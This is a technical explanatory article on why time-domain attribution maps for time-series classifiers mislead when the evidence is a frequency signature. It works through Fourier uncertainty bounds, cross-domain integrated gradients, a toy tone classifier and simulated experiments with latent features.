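# Why time-domain attribution fails when the evidence is a frequency signature, and the sparsity and locality assumptions behind it

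## Signals, spectra and attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. It is also called a saliency map or relevance map, and a method that produces one is called an explainer. In a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a coloured overlay. A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a sound recording or the electrical trace of a heart. Its parts are usually time steps, so the overlay marks moments.

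Time-domain attribution works well when the evidence occurs at a particular moment. But suppose a classifier has to pick out one-second recordings that contain two steady hums, one at 50 cycles per second and one at 120. Both hums last the whole recording, so every tenth of a second is about equally informative. In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) point out that the evidence for a class of this kind is neither sparse (confined to a few time steps) nor localised (confined to one part of the recording). Over frequencies, the two hums take up only two entries.

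A frequency signature is a set of frequencies whose presence or strength defines a class. When the classes are two steady hums, a map over frequencies seems clearly more informative than a map over time steps. The advantage is less clear for real recordings, where a rhythm may come and go, or where a rhythm and a brief event both count as evidence.

### Signals and their spectra

A sampled signal is a list of $N$ values, $x[0], x[1], \dots, x[N-1]$, from measurements at a fixed rate of $f_s$ samples per second. The list is the signal's time-domain description. Its frequency-domain description consists of sinusoids, which UBC Math's *Frequency, Amplitude and Phase* defines as signals of the form

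$$x[n] = A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \phi\right).$$

The amplitude $A$ is the height of the wave, the frequency $k$ is the number of full cycles in $N$ samples, and the phase $\phi$ sets where in its cycle the wave starts. With $N=8$, $k=2$, $A=1$ and $\phi=0$, the list is $(1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0)$.

Every sampled signal is a sum of waves like this, and the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) finds them. In the form that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Analysis in Frequency Domain*, give, the transform and its inverse are

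$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-j 2\pi k n/N}, \qquad x[n] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X[k]\, e^{\,j 2\pi k n/N},$$

where $j$ is the square root of $-1$. To get $X[k]$, one multiplies the signal sample by sample with a wave of frequency $k$ and adds up the products. If the signal contains that frequency the products pile up; if not, they cancel. Each $X[k]$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the component and whose angle gives its phase. The magnitudes, laid out in order of $k$, are the spectrum. Since the inverse rebuilds the signal exactly, the two descriptions hold the same information. (Some texts put the factor $1/N$ in the forward transform instead, which rescales every entry alike.)

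UBC Math shows that the DFT of a single sinusoid completing a whole number of cycles has just two non-zero entries, both of magnitude $AN/2$, at positions $k$ and $N-k$. The eight-sample wave above becomes $(0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0)$. The entry at $N-k$ mirrors the one at $k$. Every real-valued signal has this symmetry, so a real signal of even length $N$ has only $N/2+1$ distinct entries. At 1,000 samples per second, the two hums occupy 2 of 501 distinct frequency entries but practically all of the 1,000 time steps.

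Neither the time domain nor the frequency domain represents every signal compactly. A lone click, $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, has the DFT $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, so it is as diffuse over frequency as a hum is over time.

Phase explains why the peaks of a time-domain attribution map can be unhelpful. MIT's *Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) compares a sinusoid with a copy shifted by an eighth of a cycle. The two have the same spectrum except for phase, but their crests fall on different samples. For a classifier that relies only on frequency, no crest matters more than another. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with a model that classifies the frequency of a single sinusoid.

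Frequency resolution has a limit too. Entry $k$ stands for a frequency of $k f_s/N$ cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), so neighbouring entries are $f_s/N$ apart. For a recording of $L$ seconds that spacing is $1/L$ Hz, and components closer together than this blur together. The lecture notes from MIT give the example of two waves, one with 4 cycles per 100 samples and the other with 4.5. Separating them takes a window of more than 200 samples, and in 200 samples they complete 8 and 9 full cycles. Over 100 samples, the slower wave falls exactly on entry 4, but the faster one falls between entries 4 and 5 and its energy spreads over several entries, an effect called spectral leakage. Because of leakage, the two-entry spectrum is a special case, and real spectra are only approximately sparse.

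MIT's *Discrete Fourier Transform 2* (2025) illustrates the limit with a cello recording sampled 44,100 times per second. With 1,024 samples, about 23 milliseconds, the spectrum has one broad peak near 301 Hz, which lies between D (293.66 Hz) and E-flat (311.13 Hz), so the note can't be identified. With 32,768 samples, about three quarters of a second, the spectrum has two distinct peaks, at 292 and 307 Hz, because the cello was playing both notes. Padding the short extract with zeros makes the plot denser but doesn't separate the notes any better, because the zeros add no data.

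A plain DFT covers the whole recording and gives no direct indication of when a component was present. The short-time DFT recovers some of that. It slides a window $w[n]$ along the signal in steps of $s$ samples and transforms each windowed piece separately:

$$X[k,m] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n+ms]\, w[n]\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N}.$$

Here $N$ is the length of the window and $m$ counts its positions. MIT's *Short-Time Fourier Transform* (2026) has the same formula with a $1/N$ in front. Plotting the squared magnitudes over time and frequency gives a spectrogram, which shows the signal in the time-frequency domain. The window length trades time resolution against frequency resolution. A 25-millisecond window places an event to within 25 milliseconds but separates only frequencies about 40 Hz apart, while a one-second window separates frequencies 1 Hz apart but blurs the timing of events within that second.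 No window avoids this trade-off, which follows from a mathematical uncertainty bound.

### Four ways to score an input

Let $F$ be a trained model with a single output, such as the probability of a class, and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input. The simplest explainer is gradient times input, which scores entry $i$ as $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe it as the natural extension of what practitioners do with linear models, which is to multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. They also show that it can fail, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input scores zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

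Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by adding up gradients along the way. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence: a black image, or for a recording a flat line at zero. The score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, as it should be. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The 2017 paper also argued that only this method satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report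 that others have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and give new sets of axioms that do characterize the method uniquely.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and hands the score back through the network one layer at a time. If $z_{ab}$ is the amount that neuron $a$ contributed to neuron $b$ in the layer above, then $a$ receives

$$R_a = \sum_b \frac{z_{ab}}{\sum_{a'} z_{a'b}}\, R_b .$$

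In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Total relevance is the same in every layer, and Vielhaben and colleagues treat this conservation as the method's central property. Different definitions of $z_{ab}$ give different propagation rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on a network's wiring as well as the function it computes, so two networks with identical outputs can yield different maps.

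Masking measures how the model's output changes when parts of the input are replaced. A mask is a set of weights $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the masked input is $m_i x_i + (1-m_i)p_i$, where $p_i$ is a stand-in such as zero or a local average. If the output barely changes when $m_i$ is near 0, entry $i$ did not matter much. Some explainers average thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked input. Others learn one mask by gradient descent, and these need a penalty on the mask's size, since a mask that keeps every entry reproduces the output perfectly without showing which entries matter.

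For a linear model $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule all give $w_i x_i$, and setting entry $i$ to zero lowers the output by the same amount. None of these four methods requires the $x_i$ to be time samples. They can also be Fourier coefficients, as long as one can run the model on them. Putting an inverse transform in front of a trained model makes this possible, and Vielhaben and colleagues call this a virtual inspection layer. The choice of explanation domain, the representation over which one draws the map, is therefore separate from the choice of explainer. In practice, the domain is mostly chosen by habit to match the model's input format.

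### Sparse, localised and smooth

People who look at attribution maps tend to want them to be sparse, localised and smooth, and these properties are easy to confuse. A map is sparse if few of its entries differ appreciably from zero, localised if its large entries are next to one another, and smooth if neighbouring entries have similar values. For example, the map $(0,0,0,1,1,0,0,0)$ is sparse and localised, while $(0,1,0,0,0,0,1,0)$ is just as sparse but not localised. The constant map $(1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1)$ is perfectly smooth, but it is not sparse and does not single out any entry.

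Two of the properties have standard measures. Complexity is the Shannon entropy of the scores after dividing each by the total:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|m_i|}{\sum_{i'} |m_{i'}|},$$

where $m_i$ is now the map's score for entry $i$. It is zero when one entry holds everything and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all $N$ entries are equal. Total variation is the sum of absolute differences between neighbours, $\sum_i |m_{i+1} - m_i|$, and a low value means a smooth map.

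| Map | Large entries | Entropy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,1,1,0,0,0) | two, adjacent | 0.69 | 2 |
| (0,1,0,0,0,0,1,0) | two, far apart | 0.69 | 4 |
| (1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0) | four, alternating | 1.39 | 7 |
| (1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1) | none stands out | 2.08 | 0 |

The top two rows tie because entropy ignores the order of the entries. A map that marks a tenth of its entries has the same entropy whether the marks form two peaks or are scattered across the whole axis, so Brüsch and colleagues add total variation to their evaluation.

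Entropy and total variation need to be compared with care when the maps lie in different domains. The maximum entropy depends on the number of entries. A completely uninformative map over 8,000 time steps scores $\ln 8000 \approx 8.99$, while an equally uninformative one over the 4,001 distinct frequencies of the same recording scores 8.29, so the frequency map looks simpler without being any more informative. Total variation depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles it. It does not depend on steepness, so a gradual rise from 0 to 1 and back gives a total variation of 2, the same as a sudden one.

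A simple map can be wrong. Two tests measure its faithfulness, meaning whether the entries it marks are the ones that drive the model. The deletion test removes or scrambles the highest-scoring entries and measures how far the output falls; a larger drop indicates a more faithful map. The insertion test keeps only the highest-scoring entries and measures how much of the output remains. Brüsch and colleagues keep the top 10% and report the mean probability that the model still gives to the true class.

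Sundararajan and colleagues raise a concern about deletion in images: the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Deletion also causes problems for signals. Setting one sample to zero amounts to adding a click, which contains every frequency, so deleting each time step slightly disturbs the whole spectrum. Deleting a frequency component changes nearly every time step. Deleting ten per cent of the features is therefore a different intervention in each domain, and a higher faithfulness score in one of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

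### What carried over from images

Many attribution methods were developed on photographs, where it is reasonable to assume that the evidence is sparse and local because an object occupies a patch of neighbouring pixels. When a map highlights a compact region, it supplies only a location, but the reader can look there and recognise a dog's ear without explanation.

A single time step is seldom interpretable on its own. One sample of a sound wave is a number for air pressure at an instant, and a few hundred in a row still look like a wiggle. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, point out that no one can read a spoken digit from its waveform and that many raw signals look like noise even to specialists. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a comparison across images, text and time series in which users preferred, for time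 series, similar examples from the training data to a signal overlaid with scores.

Most of the explainers available in time series software were designed for other kinds of data. Peter and colleagues reviewed six packages that support time series and counted 51 explainers. Of these, 16 were designed for time series, and only one can produce a map over frequencies. The packages also contain 52 evaluation measures, of which two are specific to time series and none to the frequency domain. These counts understate the research because they leave out explainers that exist only as a paper and its code, such as FLEXtime, but they fairly represent what a practitioner can readily install. The review also found that nominally identical explainers can produce substantially different maps in different packages, so a poor map may be due to the implementation rather than the domain.

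Peter and colleagues contrast spoken digits with the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the body. Cardiologists have well-defined names for the shapes in an electrocardiogram. They can recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from the shape of the trace in two particular channels, so a time-domain attribution map that marks those stretches shows them something they already know how to read.

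## A classifier of pure tones

Nobody knows for certain which features of an electrocardiogram a trained network relies on, so when its attribution map looks odd, either the explainer or the network may be at fault. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) avoid this problem by setting a small network's weights by hand. The network separates slow tones from faster ones, and because they designed every step, they can check an attribution map against how the network works.

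### A network with a known mechanism

Each input is a single sinusoid, $\cos(2\pi\xi t+\phi)$. For class one, Kechris and colleagues draw the frequency $\xi$ from a normal distribution centred on 1 Hz, and for class two from one centred on 4 Hz. The network has two channels. Each channel filters the signal, sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and averages the result over time:

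$$F_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \max\big(0,\,(w_c * x)[n]\big),$$

where $w_c * x$ is the signal after filter $c$. The first filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the second passes frequencies above it.

A filter can change only the amplitude and phase of a sinusoid. It multiplies the amplitude $a$ by a factor $b$, the filter's gain at that frequency. ReLU then keeps the upper half of each cycle, and the average over a whole cycle is

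$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} ab\cos\theta\, d\theta = \frac{ab}{\pi}.$$

A 1 Hz tone gives about $a/\pi$ in the first channel and almost nothing in the second, and a 4 Hz tone does the reverse. The tone's phase doesn't affect these values.

Kechris and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to one tone from each class. The frequency-domain map has a single component, at 1 Hz for the first tone and 4 Hz for the second, which agrees with the mechanism. The time-domain map has periodic highlights, and it is hard to see how the highlighted points lead to the output.

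For a network this small, one can work out the time map with pen and paper. Doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is the same all along the path from a zero baseline, and integrated gradients reduces to gradient times input. Suppose that both filters are ideal, with gain 1 on one side of the cutoff, gain 0 on the other and no delay. Write $\theta_n$ for the phase of the tone at step $n$, and set $a=1$. The scores are then

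$$\text{1 Hz: } \frac1N\Big[\tfrac12\cos\theta_n + \tfrac1\pi(1+\cos 2\theta_n)\Big], \qquad \text{4 Hz: } \frac{1}{2N}\,|\cos\theta_n| .$$

Both sets add up to $1/\pi$, as they should. But in the 1 Hz map each crest scores about eight times as much as each trough, and some time steps between them score slightly below zero. The low-pass filter causes this imbalance because it also lets a constant offset through, so raising any sample raises the output a little. Someone who had only this map might reasonably conclude that the network detects one peak per second. The 4 Hz map has no such imbalance, but it peaks eight times per second, which is twice the tone's frequency.

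### One tone over a thousand steps

A still simpler model shows where the doubling comes from. Take one second of a 50 Hz hum at 1,000 samples per second, so that $x[n]=\cos\theta_n$ with $\theta_n = 2\pi\cdot 50\,n/1000+\phi$. Let the model be a linear detector matched to it, $F(x)=\sum_n w_n x[n]$ with $w_n = \tfrac{2}{N}\cos\theta_n$. Its output is exactly 1. Gradient times input gives

$$m_n = w_n x[n] = \frac{2}{N}\cos^2\theta_n = \frac{1}{N}\big(1+\cos 2\theta_n\big).$$

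Squaring a sine wave produces a constant plus a wave at twice the frequency, so the time map of a 50 Hz hum has spectral peaks at 0 and 100 Hz and nothing at 50 Hz. Taking the DFT of the map therefore does not recover the evidence.

The scores are positive and sum to 1, so they serve directly as the $p_i$ in the entropy formula. With $u = 2\theta_n$,

$$H = \ln N - \overline{(1+\cos u)\ln(1+\cos u)} = \ln 1000 - (1-\ln 2) \approx 6.91 - 0.31 = 6.60,$$

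where the bar denotes the average over a cycle and 6.91 is the maximum. The highest-scoring fraction $q$ of the steps holds a share $q + \sin(\pi q)/\pi$ of the total, which for $q=0.1$ is about 0.20, twice what a flat map would give.

The frequency map divides the detector's output equally between the DFT entries at 50 and 950, which are mirror images of each other. The full DFT also has 1,000 entries, so both maps have the same maximum entropy and the comparison is fair.

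| | Map over time steps | Map over frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy (maximum 6.91) | about 6.60 | 0.69 |
| Share held by the top 10% of entries | about 20% | 100% |
| Total variation, peak scaled to 1 | about 200 | 4 |

The linear detector works only if the hum arrives in step with it. If the hum is a quarter of a cycle late, the products cancel and the output is zero. A detector that measures amplitude at any phase, $F(x) = \tfrac{2}{N}|X[50]|$, avoids this problem. Its gradient at the input is again $\tfrac2N\cos\theta_n$, so the formula for the map stays the same. If the hum is then delayed by 5 milliseconds, a quarter of its cycle, the output is still 1, but the steps that had the top score swap scores with the steps that had zero. Averaging the map over many recordings with random phases doesn't help, because the average is flat.

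### How sparse a signal and its spectrum can be

The near-flat map is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $N_t$ be the number of non-zero samples in a signal and $N_f$ the number of non-zero entries in its DFT. For any signal that is not zero throughout,

$$N_t\, N_f \ge N .$$

David Donoho and Philip Stark published this bound in *Uncertainty Principles and Signal Recovery* (1989), though *Effective support, Dirac combs, and signal recovery* (2024) credits Matolcsi and Szucs with an earlier version.

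*The uncertainty principle* (Wigderson and Wigderson, 2020) proves the bound in a few lines. Each DFT entry is a sum of samples multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so the largest entry cannot exceed the sum of the samples' magnitudes, which is at most $N_t$ times the largest sample. The inverse transform has the same form with a factor $1/N$, so the largest sample is at most $N_f/N$ times the largest DFT entry. Combining the two inequalities gives $N_t N_f \ge N$.

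A real tone that completes a whole number of cycles has two non-zero DFT entries, so with $N=1000$, at least 500 of its samples must be non-zero. The 50 Hz hum with $\phi=0$ has 900 non-zero samples, because the wave is exactly zero at the other 100. A 250 Hz tone, $(1,0,-1,0,\dots)$, has exactly 500, the minimum.

The bound limits how many entries are non-zero but not where they lie, which allows an exception. A Dirac comb of length $N=900$ with a spike at every thirtieth step has 30 spikes. Its DFT is another comb with 30 non-zero entries, also 30 apart, so the pair meets the bound exactly, with $30\times 30 = 900$. The comb is sparse in both domains, with an entropy of 3.40 out of a possible 6.80 in each, but localised in neither.

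Such cases are rare. Bandeira, Lewis and Mixon, in *Discrete uncertainty principles and sparse signal processing*, describe functions like the comb as atypical. Candès and Romberg, in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions*, prove that for almost all choices of a set of time steps and a set of frequencies, no nonzero signal is confined to both, even when their combined size is of the order of $N/\sqrt{\log N}$. The comb has only $2\sqrt N = 60$ nonzero entries across time and frequency.

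Moving one of the comb's spikes by a single step raises the number of non-zero DFT entries from 30 to 900, even though the new entries are at most 2 in size, against about 30 for the original ones. Counting non-zero entries is too fragile for practical use. This is also a problem when $N$ is prime, where the number of non-zero samples and the number of non-zero DFT entries must add up to at least $N+1$. A signal of 997 samples with two non-zero DFT entries then needs at least 996 non-zero samples, while one of 1,000 samples can have as few as 500. Yet Bandeira and colleagues construct a bell-shaped signal of 211 samples, a prime number, that is its own Fourier transform and has only 99 entries above a computer's rounding error. Numerically, the two counts add up to 198, less than the required 212.

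Donoho and Stark also proved a version that tolerates small entries. Scale the signal and its spectrum so that the squares of each add up to 1. Choose $N_t$ time steps and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the square root of the energy (the sum of squares) outside them, and define $N_f$ and $\varepsilon_f$ in the same way for frequencies. As long as $\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_f$ is at most 1,

$$N_t\, N_f \ge N\big(1-\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_f\big)^2 .$$

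Two frequencies hold all of the hum's energy, so $\varepsilon_f=0$. Ignoring a tenth of the energy in time gives $\varepsilon_t = \sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$, and the bound still requires at least 234 steps. In fact, it takes about 600 steps to hold the other nine tenths of the hum's energy. Bandeira and colleagues avoid thresholds by replacing the count with $(\sum|x_i|)^2/\sum |x_i|^2$, a continuous measure that obeys the same bound. For the hum, this measure is about 800 in time and 2 in frequency.

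### Gradients obey the bound, products need not

The bound concerns a signal and its own DFT, and two attribution maps are not automatically such a pair. Gradients are. Write $g_n=\partial F/\partial x[n]$ for the gradient over time and split each Fourier coefficient into real and imaginary parts, $X[k]=p_k+jq_k$. Changing $p_k$ by a small amount changes sample $n$ by $\tfrac1N\cos(2\pi kn/N)$ times that amount, and changing $q_k$ changes it by $-\tfrac1N\sin(2\pi kn/N)$ times the amount. By the chain rule,

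$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_k} + j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_k} = \frac1N\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} g_n\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N}.$$

The right-hand side is the DFT of the time gradient, divided by $N$. (The usual complex derivative has a minus sign in front of $j$ and a factor of one half, so it is half the conjugate of this expression.) The magnitudes are therefore those of a Fourier pair, and the bound holds exactly. If a model's gradient is concentrated on a few frequencies, its gradient over time must be spread out, except in comb-like cases.

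Gradient times input does not preserve this relationship. The time map multiplies the gradient by the signal, the frequency map multiplies the transformed gradient by the transformed signal, and the DFT of a product is not the product of the DFTs. Suppose the input to the linear 50 Hz detector is a click, $(1,0,0,\dots,0)$, with $\phi=0$. The output is 0.002. The time map assigns all of it to the first step, since every other sample is zero. The frequency map assigns all of it to the entries at 50 and 950, since the detector responds to no other frequencies. The maps have one and two nonzero entries, a product of 2, whereas the product for a Fourier pair would be at least 1,000. Both maps are correct. The time map shows when the energy arrived, and the frequency map shows which part of it the detector responded to.

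In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025), Rezaei, Halev and Liu use violations of the bound to test whether separately computed time and frequency maps highlight different features. They apply the tolerant version because most explainers give every entry at least a small score, which makes $N_t=N_f=N$, and the exact bound then always holds.

### Integrated gradients for a complex spectrum

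The integrated gradients formula assumes real inputs, but Fourier coefficients are complex. Kechris and colleagues extend it to complex inputs with a method they call cross-domain integrated gradients. Let $T$ be an invertible, differentiable transform, such as the DFT, and let $z=T(x)$. As with a virtual inspection layer, they place the inverse transform in front of the trained network $F$, which gives the composite model $G(z) = F(T^{-1}(z))$.

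Now treat each complex coefficient $z_k=p_k+jq_k$ as two real inputs, apply ordinary integrated gradients to all of them, and add the two scores that belong to the same coefficient. With a straight path $z(\alpha)$ from the transformed baseline $z'=p'+jq'$ to $z$, this gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial G}{\partial p_k}\,(p_k-p_k') + \frac{\partial G}{\partial q_k}\,(q_k-q_k')\right] d\alpha .$$

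Completeness follows directly. By the chain rule, the integrands for all $k$ add up to the rate at which $G$ changes along the path, so the scores sum to $G(z)-G(z')$, which equals $F(x)-F(x')$. With the complex derivative $\partial G/\partial z_k=\tfrac12(\partial G/\partial p_k - j\,\partial G/\partial q_k)$, the formula shortens to

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\!\left[\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k-z_k')\right] d\alpha ,$$

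which automatic differentiation software can evaluate with one extra inverse transform per step.

For the DFT, a straight path in frequency is also a straight path in time. The time map and the frequency map therefore use the same gradients at the same intermediate signals and differ only in how they divide the total. If $\bar g_n$ is the average gradient at step $n$ along the path, a zero baseline gives

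$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \frac{|X[k]|}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\bar g_n\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\phi_k\right),$$

where $\phi_k$ is the phase of $X[k]$. Each frequency component scores highly if its wave lines up with the gradient. Kechris and colleagues show that, for the DFT, this is equivalent to the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, which converts the time-domain scores.

For one channel of the toy network with a zero baseline, they derive the score of a tone exactly. A coefficient of zero does not move along the path, so its score is zero. Only the tone has a non-zero coefficient, and by completeness it receives the entire output:

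$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{tone}} = F(x) = \frac{ab}{\pi}.$$

In a full DFT, the tone's entry and its mirror image each get half the score. For tones of equal amplitude, the score is proportional to the filter's gain. Kechris and colleagues varied the frequency of the test tone and plotted the scores, producing a curve that can be compared with each filter's frequency response, the part of the mechanism that decides the class.

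The sweep is much better evidence than a single map. With a zero baseline, a pure tone's frequency map must peak at the tone whatever the network does, because every other coefficient is zero and gets no score. Suppose a model returns only the first sample, $F(x)=x[0]$. For a 50 Hz hum with $\phi=0$, its frequency map is identical to that of the 50 Hz detector, with half the score at 50 and half at 950. The frequency map is misleading here, while the time map correctly gives the first step the only non-zero score. A sweep would distinguish the two models, because this one responds equally to tones of every frequency.

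Multiplying by the input causes a similar problem in images. Kechris and colleagues cite an analysis by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which integrated gradients, applied to a one-layer convolutional network, becomes little more than an edge detector. Kechris and colleagues also caution that an explainer will produce a clean-looking but misleading map if the user picks the wrong domain.

Kechris and colleagues also use cross-domain integrated gradients beyond frequencies, with transforms that separate a trend from a seasonal pattern or split a multichannel brain recording into statistically independent sources. For a seizure detector, keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the estimated seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source.

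They also compared its Fourier version with TIMING, a variant of integrated gradients that scores time steps. The measure adds up the changes in a model's output as the marked features are replaced, here with zeros, and higher is better. The Fourier maps scored higher on sensor readings from chip manufacturing (0.772 against 0.674) and on epilepsy recordings (0.144 against 0.060). The time maps scored higher on the power use of freezers (0.409 against 0.252) and on boiler data (1.578 against 1.335). These gaps are only a rough guide, because removing a frequency and removing a time step are different interventions, but they do not support the idea that frequency maps are better for time series in general.

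### A correct map can be uninformative

Completeness, the property that a time map's scores add up to the output, is weak evidence that the map is sound. Sundararajan and colleagues present it as a sanity check on whether a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. It fixes only the total and leaves 999 of the 1,000 scores free. A flat map with 0.001 at every step passes, and so does a map that puts everything on the first step.

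A better defense of the map is that, for the linear detector, each score is individually correct. Setting a sample at a crest to zero lowers the output by exactly 0.002, and setting a sample at a zero crossing to zero changes nothing, as the map indicates. No other map over time steps could describe the effect of removing single samples more accurately. But most people would ask what the detector responds to, and the map doesn't help much with that question.

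A loudness meter, $F(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2N\sum_n x[n]^2}$, weights all frequencies equally, but for a 50 Hz hum of amplitude 1 it gives the same output as the phase-independent 50 Hz detector, 1, and the same time map, $\tfrac1N(1+\cos2\theta_n)$. Their frequency maps are also identical, so a single pure tone can't distinguish the two models in either domain.

When a 120 Hz hum of the same amplitude is added, the detector's output stays at 1, and its frequency map assigns all of it to 50 Hz and none to 120 Hz. The loudness meter's output rises to 1.41, and its frequency map assigns 0.71 to each hum. The frequency maps therefore show which model does not respond to the 120 Hz hum. The time maps of both models cover the whole second. The detector's map ripples at 70, 100 and 170 Hz, and the meter's map also ripples at 240 Hz. These frequencies are the sum, difference and doubles of 50 and 120 Hz,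 and none of them is in the recording.

The added hum appears in the detector's time map, even though it doesn't affect the detector's output, because the map multiplies the gradient by samples that contain both hums. Kechris and colleagues contrast this with photographs, where a nearer object hides the one behind it, so each pixel belongs to only one object. The components of a recording add together, so each sample's score covers all of them at once. An engineer who knew about the doubling could work out which frequencies matter from the time map's spectrum, but computing the frequency map directly would be easier.

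The time map becomes useful when the hum lasts for only part of the recording. If it sounds only during the first tenth of a second, the linear detector's output falls to 0.1, and all the time-domain scores lie in the first 100 steps. The frequency map still has two equal entries, at 50 and 950, and their scores would be the same if the hum had sounded during the last tenth of a second instead.

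## Simulated series and machine bearings

Researchers who simulate a network's training data can decide what separates the classes. In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) simulated some classes that differ in a short stretch of the series and others that differ in the frequency, phase or amplitude of a wave running through all of it. They call these three properties latent features because they generate the series but are not among its values. The article extends their workshop paper of the same year, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, in which they claim to be the first to identify a systematic failure of attribution maps on latent features.

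### Ten simulated tasks

Each series has 300 time steps and consists of either one sinusoid or a sum of ten, plus some noise. Schröder and Zamanian draw a frequency and a phase for each sinusoid and an amplitude for the dominant one, then let the other amplitudes decay exponentially. A network has to sort the series into two classes.

| Tasks | What separates the classes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
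| 1–4 | A shapelet of 60 steps, present in one class only | Random position, end, middle, start |
| 5–6 | Frequency of the dominant sinusoid | Ten sinusoids, one sinusoid |
| 7–8 | Phase | One sinusoid, ten sinusoids |
| 9–10 | Amplitude of the dominant sinusoid, around 1 or 3 | Ten sinusoids, one sinusoid |

A shapelet is a short, distinctive stretch of a series that identifies a class. Here the shapelet is a sum of sinusoids whose parameters come from ranges that do not overlap those of the surrounding series. It is therefore a burst of frequencies that the surrounding series lacks, and tasks 1–4 differ from tasks 5–6 mainly in how long the evidence lasts.

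Schröder and colleagues trained six classifiers. The first four were an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that processes the steps in order and carries a memory forward; an LSTM with input-cell attention, which can also use earlier inputs directly; a convolutional network (CNN); and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). The other two were an LSTM and a CNN trained with saliency-guided training, a procedure meant to produce cleaner saliency maps.

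They applied four explainers to the trained networks: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the series. Kernel SHAP also uses altered copies, and estimates how much each step adds to the output on average when it joins a random subset of the other steps. For the network with input-cell attention, the attention weights serve as a fifth map.

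### Which networks learned their task

An attribution map describes what a network does, so a network that has learned nothing can't provide a test of the explainer. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM, saliency-guided | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
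| CNN | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| CNN, saliency-guided | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| TCN | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

The plain LSTM did no better than chance on phase. A shapeless attribution map for that network doesn't count against the explainer, because the network wasn't using any evidence that the explainer could find. Phase is easiest to read at the start of the series, before differences in frequency shift the waves out of alignment, so the LSTM may have lost that information by step 300.

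All six networks did well on the frequency tasks, where 100% was impossible because the two classes' frequency ranges overlap. Poor training therefore can't explain poor maps on those tasks. The shapelet tasks are the less reliable part of the experiment. They are supposed to show that the explainers work when the evidence is local, but the CNN scored only 62% on them. If that figure is an average over the four tasks, and none fell below 50%, at most one can have exceeded 75%.

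### What the maps showed

Schröder and colleagues judged the maps by eye and with quantitative scores. When the class depended on a latent feature, they found no interpretable output. Some explainers scored better than others on average, but their scores varied from task to task.

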